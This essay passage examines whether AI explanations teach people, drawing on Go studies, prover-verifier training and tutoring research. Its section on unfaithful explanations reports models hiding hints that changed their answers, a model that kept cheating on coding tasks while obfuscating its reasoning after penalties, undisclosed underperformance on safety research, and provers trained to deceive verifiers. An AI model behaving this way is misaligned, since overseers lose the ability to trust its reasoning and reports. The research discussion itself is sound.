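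In the second experiment, participants could not work out a relational concept from examples, but they could apply it correctly after reading the definition that a learning program had found.

Passing Michie's test doesn't require full understanding, though. A pupil told that *n*³ − *n* is always a multiple of 6 will correctly answer every question about whether it is divisible by 6, but may have no idea why.

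Explanations can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses called the Island Game. A program had learned rules for winning, and the researchers turned them into text and pictures. The rules depend on "pairs", where a pair is two of your marks in a line whose third space is empty. The short rule, for winning in two moves, is to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can then block only one of your pairs. The longer rule, for winning in three moves, is to make one pair such that, after your opponent blocks it, you can win in two.

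The main comparison involved 58 people with middling scores at the start, half of whom saw the explanations. On two-move wins, those who saw them did better afterwards than those who had only practised (*p* = 0.028). If the explanations had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. On three-move wins, the scores of people who saw the explanations fell (*p* = 0.005). The groups were small, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

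Ai and colleagues explain the result with a "cognitive window". An explanation helps if a person can hold it in mind and apply it with less effort than working out the answer unaided. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) connects this with Michie's human window. Teaching the parts of a long rule in order can sometimes bring it inside the window. In later experiments, explanations given in sequence helped people rediscover merge sort, a method for sorting a list.

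Researchers wrote the templates for all these explanations by hand. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models write the explanations instead. The task was to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test splits the suspect parts evenly. With eight suspect parts, splitting them four and four always leaves four, while splitting them one and seven usually leaves seven. The researchers analysed results from 144 people, who learned from examples alone or from examples with either a machine-written explanation or a short one by an expert.

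Three language models acted as judges, including the two that had written the explanations, and gave the machine-written versions higher marks than the handmade templates from earlier studies. But people who read the machine-written versions did no better on circuits or on two related problems than people who had no explanations. The expert's explanations did not help the participants as a whole either, though they did seem to help those who had started well. The researchers found that effect by dividing up the data afterwards, so another experiment is needed to confirm it. They suspect that the machine-written versions were too wordy. The models were also from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may write better lessons. The mismatch between the judges' marks and what people learned is the more lasting problem, because a company that trains models on such marks could end up with explanations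 that keep scoring higher without teaching people any more.

Mario Krenn and colleagues (2022) argue in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* that an AI system has gained scientific understanding if it can transfer that understanding to a human expert. In their proposed test, a teacher, either a person or a machine, explains a theory to a human student. A referee then questions the two separately in a range of contexts. If the referee can't tell a difference in quality between their explanations, the teacher counts as having understood the theory.

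A sceptic could object that a good textbook also transfers understanding without having any. The referee's questions partly meet this objection, since a textbook can't respond to them. The weak reading of the handover argument concerns only what people understand, so for that reading only the student's performance matters. The test also needs a referee who can recognise a good explanation, and there may be no such person for a finding that nobody understands yet.

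### What Go players learned

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and from 2017 anyone could download a superhuman program. Professionals now train with these programs but are not allowed to use them in matches, so their moves there reflect what they have learned.

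*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It used the program KataGo to estimate a player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. Each move's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that gave a 52 per cent chance when KataGo's gave 55 scored 97. The average score hardly changed for the first 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

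The researchers also noted when each game first departed from every earlier game on record. After the programs appeared, that point came earlier, although it should come later each year as the stock of recorded games grows. New moves also got better. Before the programs, they scored about 0.61 points lower than comparable familiar moves, and afterwards only about 0.09 points lower.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar improvement in an analysis of 749,190 moves from 2015 to 2019. Before the programs were available, a professional's move lowered the player's chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the best move. This loss then shrank by about 30 per cent, with younger players improving most. Players also chose the move the program rated best more often, so they may simply have memorised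 its answers.

Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways. The roughly 60 per cent of moves that didn't match the program's choice had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and by move 21, 99 per cent of games are in positions new to the record. Replies made just after an opponent departed from the program's line, where a memorised sequence would be no use, had improved too. The researchers also added 600,000 computer-generated moves to the record, as if the moves predated AlphaGo, so that a copied idea would no longer count as new, and the rise in novelty barely changed.

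These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised sequences, but they don't show that players learned why the moves work. A professional could pick up a general habit from the programs, such as invading a corner early, and apply it well in new positions without being able to explain it. That habit would improve even the moves that differ from the program's first choice.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players. For a year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, players could study its games but could not query it, and their play hardly improved. It improved markedly after October 2017, when open programs let them enter any position and see the chance of winning after each move and the program's predicted continuations. Professionals who were doing military service and had no access to the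 programs did not improve.

The three researchers conclude that players need to see an AI system's reasoning, not just its actions. But the open programs also gave players unlimited practice and immediate correction, which could explain the improvement. And a list of continuations with percentages gives players material for working out a reason, but isn't itself a reason in the ordinary sense.

The improvement was also confined to the first 50 moves. Between moves 51 and 140, where fights across the board affect one another and a player has to reason about an unfamiliar position, the three researchers found no clear change. Players may have learned openings and little else, or the middle of the game may have become harder. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another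 in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Modern players leave more of these connected problems open at once than earlier players did. If they face harder positions and make mistakes no bigger than before, they have improved in a way that a simple quality score would not show. But the trend began accelerating after 2008, well before AlphaGo, so superhuman programs can't be its only cause. Human error rates still climb through the middle of the game, while those of the strongest programs stay low.

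TuesdayBornWhale, a blogger and competitive Go player, thinks the data of Shin and colleagues show that AI has had a minimal effect on human performance (*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, 2025). *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that the burst of novelty looks modest and short-lived against four centuries of recorded games, and that the variety of openings had been falling since the early 1980s. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports that variety in online chess falls as players gain experience with AI analysis.

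A Go match in July 2026 shows that training with AI can give a player skills beyond memorised preparation. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, trains with AI for more than ten hours a day, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). He played KataGo with a two-stone head start. In the first game, the program's unexpected third move made everything he had prepared useless, and he lost. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that he went on to win the series.

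Until recently, Go programs gave only numbers and continuations, and people had to work out the reasons. Dharna and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which models explain their moves in English. That could speed up learning if the explanations are right. Go players can test any explanation much more easily than scientists can, because they can play out the position against the program as many times as they like.

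### Training models to write solutions people can check

A company can also train a model to write more readably in the first place. In 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school arithmetic problems whose answers they already knew. They used a strong model, the prover, to write solutions, and a much weaker one, the verifier, to judge them. Training went in rounds:

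1. The verifier learns to predict whether a written solution is correct, using solutions already marked right or wrong.
2. The prover practises two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns one for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The researchers add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training material and start again.

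Suppose the problem is how many boxes of 12 pencils a class of 30 needs if each pupil gets two. A helpful prover calculates 30 × 2 = 60 pencils and 60 ÷ 12 = 5 boxes. A sneaky prover might add a plausible sentence about spare pencils and arrive at 6. Once the verifier has been trained on enough such tricks, it accepts the helpful prover's solutions only if they set out each step so plainly that a trick would show.

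Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People working under a time limit also became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, though nobody had trained the models on human judgements of readability. But the same training made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people, who became less accurate at checking its solutions.

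A model rewarded only for correct answers solved the most problems, but OpenAI reported that people checking its solutions made nearly twice as many errors as they did with a less heavily trained model. Training for checkability improved accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone, a shortfall the researchers called a legibility tax. If rewarding correct answers alone raised a model's score from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, training for checkability would raise it to about 70.

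The choice between a system that is right 80 per cent of the time and one that is right 70 per cent of the time, but whose mistakes are easier to notice, depends on how wrong answers are caught. A laboratory that can test every candidate molecule cheaply would prefer the more accurate system, while a hospital that has to rely on someone noticing a mistake might do better with the other.

It may be possible to avoid the tax by having one model find the answer and another rewrite it for readers. In mathematics, Lean could then confirm that the rewritten proof is still valid. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends the game by letting the verifier question one or more provers over several turns, and tests this on a problem about networks and on checking computer code. But both the original game and this extension are far from research mathematics, where there are no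 known answers to check against and the weaker party may not know enough to ask a good question.

Checkable writing is also only part of an explanation. A verifier would accept the calculation of *n*³ − *n* for the six possible remainders, because every step is easy to confirm, and would have no reason to prefer the argument from consecutive numbers. Training of this kind helps people catch errors, which is part of what Heidari and Mohseni call critical assessment, but it does much less for comprehension.

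### Teaching through conversation

A written explanation is the same for every reader, so it will be too long for some and too brief for others. In 2025, a group including Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the chess study with grandmasters, proposed in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that models teach through conversation instead. The model would keep track of what the learner knows and believes, use that to choose what to say next, and offer help before the learner knows what to ask for. Over the conversation, the learner would also build a better picture of how the model works.

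Suppose a specialist in prime numbers wants to understand a machine-written proof that relies on unfamiliar geometry. The model could explain it much as a mathematician would to a colleague. It could start by asking the specialist to guess why a certain estimate fails without the geometry. If the guess reveals a misunderstanding, the model could use a small example to show the mistake, and skip twenty pages that the specialist already knows.

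Kim and colleagues hope that models could use this approach to teach people concepts that no human has had before. They acknowledge that a conversation covers what the learner needs and not everything the model does, so it is a poor way to look for hidden dangers. The approach also assumes that the model is trying to help, and it is hard to evaluate because the learner's replies are part of the method. Two people will have different conversations, and if one learns more, the cause may be the person, the model or the interaction between them.

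The Harvard students' progress with an AI tutor is an encouraging sign for AI tutoring. But when a model teaches something nobody else understands, no teacher can correct it if it makes a mistake.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

A model's account of its own reasoning can be false even when its answer is right. In a 2025 paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model estimated the sum along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in schools.

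That explanation correctly shows why 36 and 59 make 95, and a child could learn arithmetic from it, even though it misdescribes how the model got the answer. Any proof can likewise explain a theorem without reflecting how the model found it, because the reasons are on the page and readers can check them.

Relying on an explanation is riskier when the only evidence for it is the model's own output. If the developers of the pneumonia network had attached a language model to it and asked why asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, the explanation might have been that asthma patients take drugs that reduce inflammation in the lungs. A busy doctor could easily have believed this and missed the role of intensive care.

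A model's stated reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Claude's reasoning was longer, on average, when it left the hint out, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more honest. Further training on correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

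Those models are now old, but the evidence from 2026 gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. One model denied having the concept that Viswanath had inserted, and an OpenAI model did worse work on safety research without disclosing it.

Training a model to give better-looking reasons can make those reasons less reliable. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). With enough of this training, the model kept cheating, but its written reasoning no longer revealed this. Developers who reward explanations for sounding sensible run the same risk.

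Readers can also fool themselves, even with an honest explanation. Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions that AI tools may encourage among scientists. Scientists may think they understand something more deeply than they do, because they can produce a fluent account of it. They may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tools can test. They may also think the tools are objective, although people built them from particular data and for particular purposes.

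Psychologists knew about the first illusion long before AI. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how each one works. Most people lowered their rating after trying. An AI system that supplies the explanation on request lets its users skip this test of their own understanding. The Turkish pupils who learned less with a chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less.

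Tao has a related worry about mathematical writing. He finds that AI systems often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new idea, or even obscure it. He expects this to improve, but thinks exposition can also become too polished. People writing up a proof usually leave signs of which parts they found hard, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Readers can use these signs to see where to slow down. If an AI system removes them, every step looks equally easy, and readers don't notice where the difficulty was.

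Tao illustrates this with a page from a 1991 paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, covered in frustrated notes Tao wrote when he was young. By struggling through such papers, he came to understand how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought them out. This example risks romanticising bad writing. Plenty of people must have given up on the same papers, and an author can simply say which step is hard. AI systems could do this too, if they can tell which steps a human reader will find difficult. Tao also wants authors to describe their false starts, which current AI systems, and the companies that own them, mostly do not reveal.

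### Checking whether a reader has understood

A reader's confidence and a polished explanation are both unreliable signs of understanding, so people have to test what the reader can do without the AI system. Heidari and Mohseni tie understanding to the ability to explain, predict and contest claims, and to pass that ability on. A practical check could use three tasks, illustrated here with the explanation that *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 6 because it is the product of three consecutive integers.

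- **Predict a new case.** Is *n*³ + 5*n* always a multiple of 6? A reader who has understood will see that it equals *n*³ − *n* plus 6*n*, so it must be.
- **Find a planted error.** Someone changes the explanation to say that *two* of the three numbers are always even, so the product is always a multiple of 12. The reader should object that when *n* is 2 the numbers are 1, 2 and 3, and their product is 6.
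- **Extend the method.** Show that *n*⁵ − *n* is always a multiple of 30. The factors of 2 and 3 come from the same three consecutive numbers, but the reader needs a further idea to get the 5.

A pupil who had only memorised that *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 6 would struggle with all three. Following Michie, a second group should spend the same time with the finding but without the AI system's explanation. Without this comparison, good results might reflect the readers' ability rather than the explanation.

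Planted errors should be in the steps the argument depends on, since readers can spot a misprint without understanding the argument. Readers should also see sound versions, or they could do well by objecting to everything. A reader who guesses which passage is faulty in each of ten pairs has only about a 1 per cent chance of getting nine or more right.

In the empirical sciences, the answer to a new case is often unknown until somebody runs an experiment. A biologist who claims to understand how abaucin works could predict which mutations will make a bacterium resistant, then grow the bacteria to check. For the pneumonia network, a revealing test would be to predict what happens to asthma patients whom doctors send home. Someone who believed the story about inflammation would expect them to do well.

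These tests take specialists' time, so no field could run them on every finding. A field that does run them could also check whether understanding lasts. Readers who pass could teach a second group without help from the AI system, and that group could take the same kind of test a year later.
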